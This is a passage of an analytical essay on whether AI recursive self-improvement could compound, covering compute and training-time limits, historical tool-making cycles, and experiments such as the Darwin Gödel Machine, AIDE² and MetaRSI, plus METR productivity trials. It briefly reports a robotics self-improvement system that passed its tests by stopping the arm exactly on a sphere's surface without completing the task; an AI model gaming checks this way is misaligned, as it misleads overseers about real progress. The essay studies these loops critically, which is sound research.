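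Forethought also argues that values between 0.83 and 1 give similar results early in an explosion. This seems to understate the difference, since the table shows a threefold gap once labour has grown a thousandfold. Forethought ends by estimating a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

### How fast compute is growing

Holding compute fixed helps isolate the effect of software, but companies are adding chips quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The ceiling on research input rises with it, so even with an elasticity of 0.5, a company with unlimited AI labour and a constant share of those chips could increase its research input 3.3-fold a year. That growth would be rapid, but it wouldn't be self-sustaining acceleration because it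 depends on a steady supply of new chips.

The cost is rising almost as quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Research takes a large part of these budgets. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put Anthropic's total expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for running models for customers.

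This growth can't continue for long. Anthropic's current rate of about $40 billion a year would reach $640 billion a year after two more years of fourfold growth, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter, five of the largest technology companies would together be investing more cash than their operations brought in. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Local opposition, which stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, may be another obstacle.

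### Waiting for a run to finish

Some delays remain however many chips a company has. Suppose one round of improvement takes a month, and a tenth of that, about three days, is a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI halves the time for everything else with each new round, the rounds take 1 month, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125 and so on, approaching a tenth of a month but never going below it.

With the fixed run, the company finishes only three rounds in two months, whereas infinitely many would fit without it. Growth then settles into an exponential, as on the path Ord describes, at nearly ten rounds a month. If each round doubles capability, capability still grows about a thousandfold every month. The fixed run therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but still allows an extremely fast takeoff.

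Longer waits slow growth much more. If half of the original month is unavoidable, growth settles at two rounds a month, which raises capability fourfold each month. If every round needs a two-month training run, there can be at most six rounds a year, which would raise capability 64-fold over the year.

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects training runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further would not be worthwhile.

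But companies choose how long to train, and Eth and Davidson argue that they would choose much shorter runs if progress were so fast that a new system might soon be out of date. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use some of that gain to cut training time to a third and still train the system with ten times as much effective compute as before.

If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, even an endless series of runs takes 20 months in total, so a blow-up is possible again. But shortening the runs slows progress in each round. If efficiency doubles every round, making the run 10% shorter leaves a factor of 1.8 for improving the system. Davidson roughly estimates that the need to retrain would multiply the time from fully automated AI research to superhuman AI by one to three.

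This works only if the runs can keep getting shorter. Each update to a model during training builds on the one before, so adding chips shortens a run only up to a point. Other steps may take a fixed amount of time for reasons unrelated to computing. If every new system needed a week of testing with real customers, for example, a company could complete at most 52 rounds a year, however good its algorithms were.

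## What earlier tools did to the making of tools

People used tools to make better tools long before AI, so the models can be checked against some history. In the blog post that introduced UberTool, Hanson described a network where one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. The network can contain cycles. For example, better lathes might lead to better engines, better engines to cheaper steel, and cheaper steel to better lathes. If a cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement.

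Hanson thought most of these storms were brief, and counted at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Elsewhere in the debate he lists three such transitions: humans displacing chimps, farmers displacing hunters, and industry displacing farming. That suggests a low success rate, but it is hard to turn into a probability because nobody has counted the storms that died out.

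### Lathes and compilers

Machine tools are probably the purest example of tools that make tools. Around 1800, the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut accurate screws, using another screw as a guide. A machinist could use it to cut the guide screws for more lathes. But a lathe copies the errors in its guide screw into every screw it cuts, so to make a more accurate lathe, someone had to find those errors and work out how to correct them.

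Precision still improved enormously. In 1776, the steam-engine maker Matthew Boulton was pleased with a 50-inch cylinder that was accurate to within the thickness of a shilling. By 1851, the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth was exhibiting a machine that could measure a millionth of an inch. But engineers didn't get thousands of times faster at designing lathes. Extra precision does little for a machine once its parts fit together. Precision kept improving largely because people kept finding new things to make that needed more of it.

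Compilers are a more extreme case, because they can work on themselves. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, its makers can run it on its own code. As Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate with Hanson, this gives a faster compiler that makes the same optimisations as before. Running the new compiler on the same code again produces an identical program, so the speed improves only once.

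Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation. If it becomes 20% faster, it can try 20% more of them, which might make the next version 24% faster than the original. The version after that would be 24.8% faster, and the total speedup would never pass 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2 in the terms of Yudkowsky's reactor.

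Compilers keep getting better because programmers keep adding new optimisations, but progress is slow. wingolog's *fibs, lies, and benchmarks* (2019) mentions Proebsting's law, a rule of thumb that compiler optimisations double the speed of software every 18 years. Hardware in its heyday doubled in speed roughly every 18 months, which would make it about 4,000 times as fast over the same 18 years.

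Compilers probably helped more by making programming easier. Programmers could write in a convenient language and use it to build further languages, as when they wrote a Python interpreter in C. This added a new level of tools more than it improved an old one, and people had to design every level.

### Computers that help design computers

Chip engineers design new chips with software that runs on earlier chips, which forms a complete cycle. Computing power has also grown exponentially for decades. These two facts don't by themselves show that the cycle caused the growth, though one of Yudkowsky's readers argued roughly that.

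Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) suggests testing how much the pace of progress depends on the engineers' computers by changing those computers. Suppose Intel's engineers in 2008 had only computers from 1998. Yudkowsky guessed that the next doubling in speed might take 19 months instead of 18. With computers from 2018, it might take 17. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about 100 times as fast, so on this guess, engineers with computers 100 times as fast would make the next generation only about 6% faster.

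Yudkowsky admitted that these numbers were guesses and that he had never worked at Intel. One commenter objected that engineers couldn't simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Another commenter thought the bottleneck was getting smaller circuits to work reliably.

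The first commenter's objection only slightly weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion, because a tool can be indispensable even if better versions of it wouldn't help much. In the earlier formula for research input, with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting compute to a hundredth of its starting level reduces research input by 98%, but multiplying compute by 100 only about doubles it. Taking away the engineers' computers could therefore be a disaster even if faster ones would hardly speed up their work.

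In Yudkowsky's chip example, the engineers are programs that run on computers rather than people who use them, so chips from six doublings in the future would make the engineers work 64 times as fast.

### Engelbart's team

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart came closer than anyone else to carrying out the UberTool plan. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968, the team showed a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of about 1,000 computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. According to Hanson, the tools didn't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools.

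Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky thought the tools didn't help with the part of the work that mattered most. A word processor makes it easier to move paragraphs around, but it doesn't come up with good arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would be 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on hardware and ideas from outside. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive adds only 0.5% to that progress.

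Hanson doubted such low numbers, and asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant, because only the gains that go into making better tools can compound. This is the right distinction, but neither had measurements of those gains. The loss of funding also makes the case hard to interpret, since the team might have sped up later.

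Almost everyone now uses some version of Engelbart's ideas. Yudkowsky points to the computer mouse, which spread around the world. But the benefits went to the whole economy over several decades, and Engelbart's team never pulled far ahead of everyone else.

### How fast research gets harder

Chips are the best-measured of these cases. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) studied the research behind Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. It divided the combined R&D spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers that spending could pay for. Between 1971 and 2014 the estimate rose 18-fold, while the transistor count kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8% a year.

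The rise is between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how broadly these companies' spending is counted. Other fields show the same pattern. Research on improving soybean seeds grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while its productivity fell by a factor of 19. Across the US economy, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

The 18-fold increase in research is compatible with compounding because it was spread over about 21 doublings, each of which took only about 14% more research than the one before. In the research equation, with λ set to 1, this gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. In Yudkowsky's scenario of engineers running on their own chips, a first doubling of 24 months would be followed by one of about 14 months and one of about 8, and the formula would reach infinity in under five years. This requires factories and experiments to speed up along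 with the engineers, which is a strong assumption.

Soybean yields, by contrast, grew by only about 1.5% a year, which implies an r of roughly 0.2. So the finding that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle whether a feedback loop would accelerate. Ideas for improving chips got harder to find slowly enough for a strong loop to accelerate anyway, but the added difficulty in soybeans would have prevented that.

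Economists also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that companies now get more patents from the same amount of R&D, and that the link between patents and productivity growth has been fairly steady. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. If they are right, some of the slowdown comes from something other than research. But patents vary in how much progress they represent, so getting more of them from the same R&D is only weak evidence that research is as productive as ever.

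Part of the dispute is about how to measure research productivity. An OECD essay gives the example of US corn yields, which rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Measured in bushels, research remained equally productive, but percentage growth fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Percentages are the better measure for tools that build tools, because the question is whether growth compounds, and adding the same number of bushels every year is linear growth.

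### The tasks left to people

Even a tool that improves exponentially may do little for overall growth if people use it only for the same few tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The productivity of the person working at that desk has risen far less.

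Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure this effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat the economy as a large set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks in their model is 0.3, so the slowest tasks, or "weak links", hold back everything else. In their estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs.

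They then imagine that businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates. At least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. This is much like the product model with a limited number of levels.

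The 87% is a rough estimate. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and the result depends heavily on its answers. If automation really went half as fast as those answers imply, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The lost growth also varies with the elasticity, from 57% at a value of 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. A loss of 134% would mean that productivity fell after 1950.

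Some evidence for the basic idea doesn't depend on ChatGPT. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of private business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. One would expect this if computers became extremely cheap and other things held back production.

It is less clear how much weak links matter in the industries most like AI research. Jones and Tonetti find that freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 20% of productivity growth in computer manufacturing and at least 50% in software.

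They also simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If the whole economy follows the historical pattern of private business, annual growth rises from 2.0% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The strength of the feedback is 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second, and growth is explosive when it exceeds 1. Even at twice that threshold, income takes about 40 years to become infinite, because machines must first take over the last weak links.

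These figures come from a preliminary version dated March 2026. In a July blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, mainly because they expect automation to happen sooner. Jones and Tonetti took their fastest rate of automation from the history of one industry. If AI can take over tasks much faster than computers did, their model would also give an earlier explosion.

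### Whether AI breaks the pattern

In all four chains, people did the designing. Better lathes, compilers and chips made designers more productive but didn't create more of them. The nearest thing to that kind of feedback was money, since chip companies could fund more research from their sales. But while transistor counts grew by 35% a year, research effort grew by only about 7%, just enough to offset the rising difficulty. The history is therefore fairly good evidence that the gains from a given kind of tool shrink, but weak evidence about what happens when the output of research can itself do research.

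Yudkowsky expected AI to be different mainly because all the technology in history came from human brains that stayed essentially the same. Moore's law describes how fast engineers with those brains could solve a series of problems, so engineers who thought faster should solve them sooner. He argued that physics would allow minds to think a million times as fast as people, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds. It would be strange if such minds still took 18 months to double the speed of a chip.

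The futurist Ray Kurzweil suggested to Yudkowsky that the problems might get harder at the same rate as the machines got smarter, which would keep Moore's law on its old path. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this. For that to happen, chips would have to become much harder to improve just as AI systems took over the research.

Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that people can count transistors but can't observe "difficulty", so a theorist could invent a difficulty curve to support any conclusion. The objection is weaker now than it was in 2013, because the figures from Bloom and colleagues provide a rough measure of difficulty. For chips, they support Yudkowsky's view, since difficulty rose far more slowly than the transistor count.

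Hanson wasn't persuaded that changing the designer's mind differed in kind from earlier innovations. Many of those also gave people something new to improve deliberately, and each created more ways to improve everything else. Yet Hanson noted that the overall growth rate had very rarely changed. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that any new kind of feedback will be strong enough to matter, but it doesn't explain why faster or more numerous researchers wouldn't speed up research.

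The weak-link argument offers an explanation. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links like these, so the large gains come late. The argument is strong for tools that leave those decisions to people. It gets weaker as AI systems learn to make the decisions well, although experiments and factories could still hold those systems back.

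At least one early program helped design itself. In the 1980s, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which solved problems using rules of thumb and had other rules for inventing and revising them. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to cases close to the extremes. Eurisko became champion of a space-battle game called Traveller without having played a human before. But it ran out of useful changes to make to itself, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules.

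Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options. Lenat had a different theory, which Hanson found plausible. It led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to give computers a huge store of everyday knowledge. On either account, Eurisko could rewrite its own rules but wasn't good enough at choosing what to write.

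## Experiments in which AI systems build or improve their own tools

Since language models became able to write code, researchers have tried many modern versions of Eurisko. In most of them, the model stays the same and the system rewrites its scaffolding, the code around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory.

When the score rises in such an experiment, the new version is better at its task, such as fixing software bugs. Compounding depends on whether it is also better at making improvements, meaning that it would write a better next version than its predecessor could, and a higher score doesn't show whether it is. In the researcher's chain, that would take a better script generator, not just a faster script.

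Rising scores don't show whether the ability to make improvements has changed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver, meaning whatever proposes and selects the changes, would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the old improver works on A and the new one works on B, the new one looks eight times as good, though they are equally good. It is just as easy to miss a real advance, because gains can shrink as the remaining problems get harder, even while the improver gets better.

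Researchers can compare an old improver with a new one by running a swap test. They give each improver an identical copy of the same system and the same budget, let it improve its copy, and then test both copies on problems that neither improver has used.

### Voyager and the Self-Taught Optimizer

Voyager, a 2023 system that played the video game Minecraft, wrote small programs for exploring and saved the useful ones in a skill library to reuse. The procedure for adding to the library stayed the same as the library grew, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places Voyager among the systems that don't rewrite the process by which they improve.

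The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) used a language model to run a program that improves other programs, then applied that program to itself without changing the model. It also tested each version of the improver on the same unseen tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the self-improved version helped when the model was GPT-4 but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so a model may have to be fairly capable before rewriting its own improver helps.

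### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead tested each change on programming problems.

The experiment started with a simple coding agent that had tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an earlier agent, which studied the logs of its own attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. Every version that could still edit code went into an archive, so a mediocre agent could become the ancestor of a good one. The agents could change their tools and ways of working, but not the underlying models or the rules for choosing agents from the archive.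 Because testing was expensive, each new agent first attempted only ten problems, and the promising ones then attempted more.

The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every new agent. It did worse, so letting the improver change helped over a whole run. However, the improver wasn't the only difference between the two runs, because they soon had different agents to improve.

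Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that codes better also improves itself better, since rewriting its own code is a coding task. However, work on a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. The system therefore picks agents by the estimated success of their whole line of descent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls "clade-level metaproductivity". *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate it from the descendants it has produced so far.

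Another successor, Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), tries to learn more from past attempts. Earlier systems usually based each change on a single failure, but here an agent can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or look at how an agent from another branch handled the same task. Its score on the 60 Polyglot problems used to guide the process rose 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%. But Chen and colleagues point out that the final scaffolding gained only 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, neither of which was used in the process. Scaffolding that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced for comparison lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

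The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its outer search procedure. In Hyperagents, a 2026 system, the agent can also edit the procedure that generates new agents. The Hyperagents paper measures the ability to improve agents directly. It freezes an improver, gives it a standard starting agent and a fixed number of attempts, and records how much better the best successor is. *What Improves, Who Drives It* cautions that equal numbers of attempts can use different amounts of resources. Chen and colleagues also don't accept the system's transfer experiment as a swap test, because the improver was transferred together with the agent it had developed with.

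### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs outside its own scaffolding by writing variations, scoring them automatically and building on the best ones. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to improve algorithms and hardware designs while the evaluator stays fixed. Some of those algorithms and designs can help train later AI models, including the ones AlphaEvolve runs on, so this is a feedback loop through software and chips.

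AlphaEvolve's feedback loop is also slow, because someone has to train a new model or manufacture a new chip before AlphaEvolve benefits from its own improvements. The benefit may also be small if the improved component accounts for little of the training time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists AlphaEvolve among systems that improve their output but not the process that produces the improvements. AlphaEvolve could therefore make many valuable discoveries without getting better at making them.

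### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

A newer experiment targets AI research, the skill that matters most for the self-improvement loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves machine-learning code and other algorithms, with a spending limit for each task. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data the inner agent never sees. The models stayed fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one.

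Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's research agent, which people had developed over two years. A good engineer might have tried some of the same changes. The new agent switches strategies when it gets stuck, and it reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history. The summary made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks and left more of the budget for further attempts.

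Luck alone can produce a result similar to the seven accepted rewrites. Chen and colleagues calculate that if none of the 99 rewrites were better than the original and their scores differed only by chance, a system that keeps every new record would still accept 4.2 of them on average. The reported score would rise even though nothing had improved. Srikanth and colleagues ran the whole process two more times, and those runs accepted two and four rewrites. If all three runs were equally long, luck would produce about 12.6 acceptances in total, and there were 13. The final agent included a rule against choosing solutions with lucky high scores, but in later tests the rule never changed which solution was chosen.

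The number of accepted rewrites is therefore almost no evidence of progress, but Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original run. However, the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so it is unclear how much the second half of the run added.

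The human-built agent made all of these rewrites, so the main run shows only that the inner agent got better at its task. To test whether it had also become better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test", which compared the agent from step 47 with the human-built one in the outer job. Each got three runs of 50 steps to improve the same inner agent.

The new agent's average final score was 0.780, and the human-built agent's was 0.782. The new agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one. A real twofold difference in speed would be very important, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. They say a decisive test would cost too much.

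The final scores may also be a poor way to compare the two. The main run ended at 0.778, so every route ended near 0.78. That could be about the highest score this model can reach on these tasks through new scaffolding. If so, even a much better improver would finish at the same score.

### A better improver with shrinking gains

Tan and colleagues have the clearest positive result. Their system, MetaRSI, can change a model's training data, its scaffolding and, through light fine-tuning, its weights. It can also revise its improver, which is the set of instructions it follows when diagnosing failures and deciding which of these changes to make. The tests, the rule for releasing a new version and the top-level agent that revises the improver all stay fixed. The main experiment used only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, so the gains couldn't come from a stronger model's help.

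The first round raised the average score on four coding and science benchmarks from about 40 to 51. Tan and colleagues then had the original improver work on one copy of the improved system and the revised improver work on another, with the same budget and hidden test problems. The revised improver added 7.2 points, almost 50% more than the original's 4.9, and did better on all four benchmarks.

This is good evidence that an AI system can get better at improving. However, the budgets weren't fully equal, because Tan and colleagues counted the cost of revising the improver separately. A stricter comparison would use a single effort budget, as the product model does, and also give the original improver the money spent on the revision.

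Both versions then continued for a total of five rounds, and the gains shrank. Between rounds two and five, the gain per round fell from 4.9 points to 0.7 with the original improver, and from 7.2 to 1.4 with continued revisions to the improver. With continued revisions, each round added a little less than 60% as much as the one before. If the decline continued at the same rate, all later rounds together would add only about two more points.

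Revising the improver raised the total gain from 20.7 points to 26.2 but didn't stop the slowdown. As with the fixed-price tools whose gains keep halving, a better start raises the limit on total gains but doesn't remove it. The average score was still only about 66 at the end, so a lack of room for improvement on the benchmarks doesn't explain the slowdown. Tan and colleagues attribute it to the system mostly making better use of abilities the model already has, and argue that new knowledge has to come from outside.

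They also let six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, improve their own scaffolding for three rounds while the models' weights stayed fixed. They tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

| Round | Average score before | Gain | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 7.3 | 37% |
| 2 | 87.3 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 3 | 90.1 | 1.2 | 12% |

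Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 90 can't gain more than 10 points. But the last column, which adjusts for the shrinking room for improvement, also falls. The table shows that scaffolding improvements for a given model can run out quickly. The models didn't necessarily get worse at improving, since the remaining tasks may just be harder than the ones they solved earlier.

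The loop inside an AI company also includes training new models, so scaffolding that has stopped improving with one model might have plenty of room to improve with the next. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training code and train a new model, but left this for later because it takes so much computing power. Fine-tuning a small model, as MetaRSI does, is a modest step in that direction. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence of diminishing returns in one level of tools than in the whole loop.

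### How often researchers test the improver

Research on self-improving AI systems has grown quickly. Chen and colleagues searched for papers that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract and found 173 by mid-October 2026, 106 of which had appeared since the beginning of September. They examined 114 studies that ran an improvement loop, including 90 that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement.

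Of those 90, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. Almost all of the 26 make some relevant comparison, and it nearly always favours the new method. But only four run the old and new improvers from identical starting points with equal budgets.

Those four are STOP, MetaRSI and two lesser-known systems, Sivia and MASS. The result for STOP depended on the model, while the new improver did better in the other three. The evidence from MASS is weaker than it looks, because MASS used a single model as agent, evaluator and improver, and its scores rose with AI judges but stayed flat on two benchmarks with automatic tests.

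The November 2026 survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists about 50 benchmarks and test procedures for self-improving systems, only eight of which evaluate the improver. It names STOP, Hyperagents, AIDE² and MetaRSI as the systems whose tests compare original and revised improvers by what they go on to produce. The survey leaves open whether gains from revising an improver can compound over many generations.

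A test of compounding would have to repeat the swap test, comparing each new improver with the one before it, always from the same starting system and with the same budget. If each new improver beat its predecessor by as large a factor as before, that would be strong evidence for compounding. MetaRSI has one clean comparison of this kind, in its second round. After that, its two versions were working on different systems, so the later gains can't show how much the improver had changed.

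Many studies also skip more basic checks. Only 22% of the 90 ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently, so the rest could be reporting one lucky run. The final test in 60% of the studies used problems that had played no part in choosing the changes. Both figures may be too high, because an AI assistant did much of the classification, and the shares were 14% and 45% in a random sample that people checked.

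These checks matter because a system can improve its score without improving much else. In one robotics experiment, the system kept accepting changes that passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The test counted the robot's arm as having reached an object once the arm entered a sphere around the object, and the system learned to stop the arm exactly on the sphere's surface. In a study on heart recordings, gains on outside benchmarks fell from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, and scores on three of the seven benchmarks dropped in the last round.

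More rounds of improvement sometimes make a system worse. The DataFoundry system performed best after two rounds, and a third lowered its score on finance problems from 66.1 to 58.3. On a benchmark where AI agents revise training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best result ended with a lower one. Keeping an archive of earlier versions lets a system return to its best one, but the extra rounds are still wasted.

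### Tests of AI research skill

Other tests measure how well AI systems do the work that goes into building AI, whether or not they use that work to improve themselves. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

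That is enormous progress in under a year, but the next model won't necessarily find another 52-fold speed-up. The gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Suppose the code takes 100 seconds at first and the chip can't do the job in less than 1.5. A 52-fold speed-up cuts the time to about 1.9 seconds, and then even a perfect programmer could make the code only 28% faster.

The results don't build on one another either. Every model starts from the same slow code, so Mythos Preview didn't start with the speed-up that Opus 4 had found. The comparison is a good measure of how much better the newer model is at this task but, as Anthropic warns, not of how much faster real training has become. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains the company's large models, which leaves less for an AI system to find.

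AI systems have also become much better at reproducing published research. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a paper's results using the paper's code and data. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum. Reproducing a result is useful for research, but someone else has already chosen the question and designed the experiment.

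In April 2026, Anthropic tested a larger part of the process by giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for the weak supervisor working alone, to 100%, for a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

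Burtsev points out that tests like these measure parts of the feedback loop but don't show how much an improvement in research skill speeds up the development of later AI systems.

The test closest to Eurisko's weakness measures how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

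Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models could often find a better idea when a researcher had chosen poorly, but they were far from matching good human research judgement.

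## How much AI tools speed up the people who use them

Most of those experiments don't involve people, but people still direct the research at AI companies. One multiplier in the chain is therefore researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a human researcher's output. With an uplift of 2, a researcher does in one month what would take her two months without AI.

### METR's trial and its follow-up

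The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, on large open-source projects where they had worked for an average of five years. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

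Tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%, an uplift of 1.25. Economics experts had forecast a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings, and the models they tested are long out of date. The more lasting result is that skilled developers who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had sped them up.

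METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result was clearly different from zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

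These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

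A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts her total time by almost half, from 80 hours to 42.4. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured cut is 4%.

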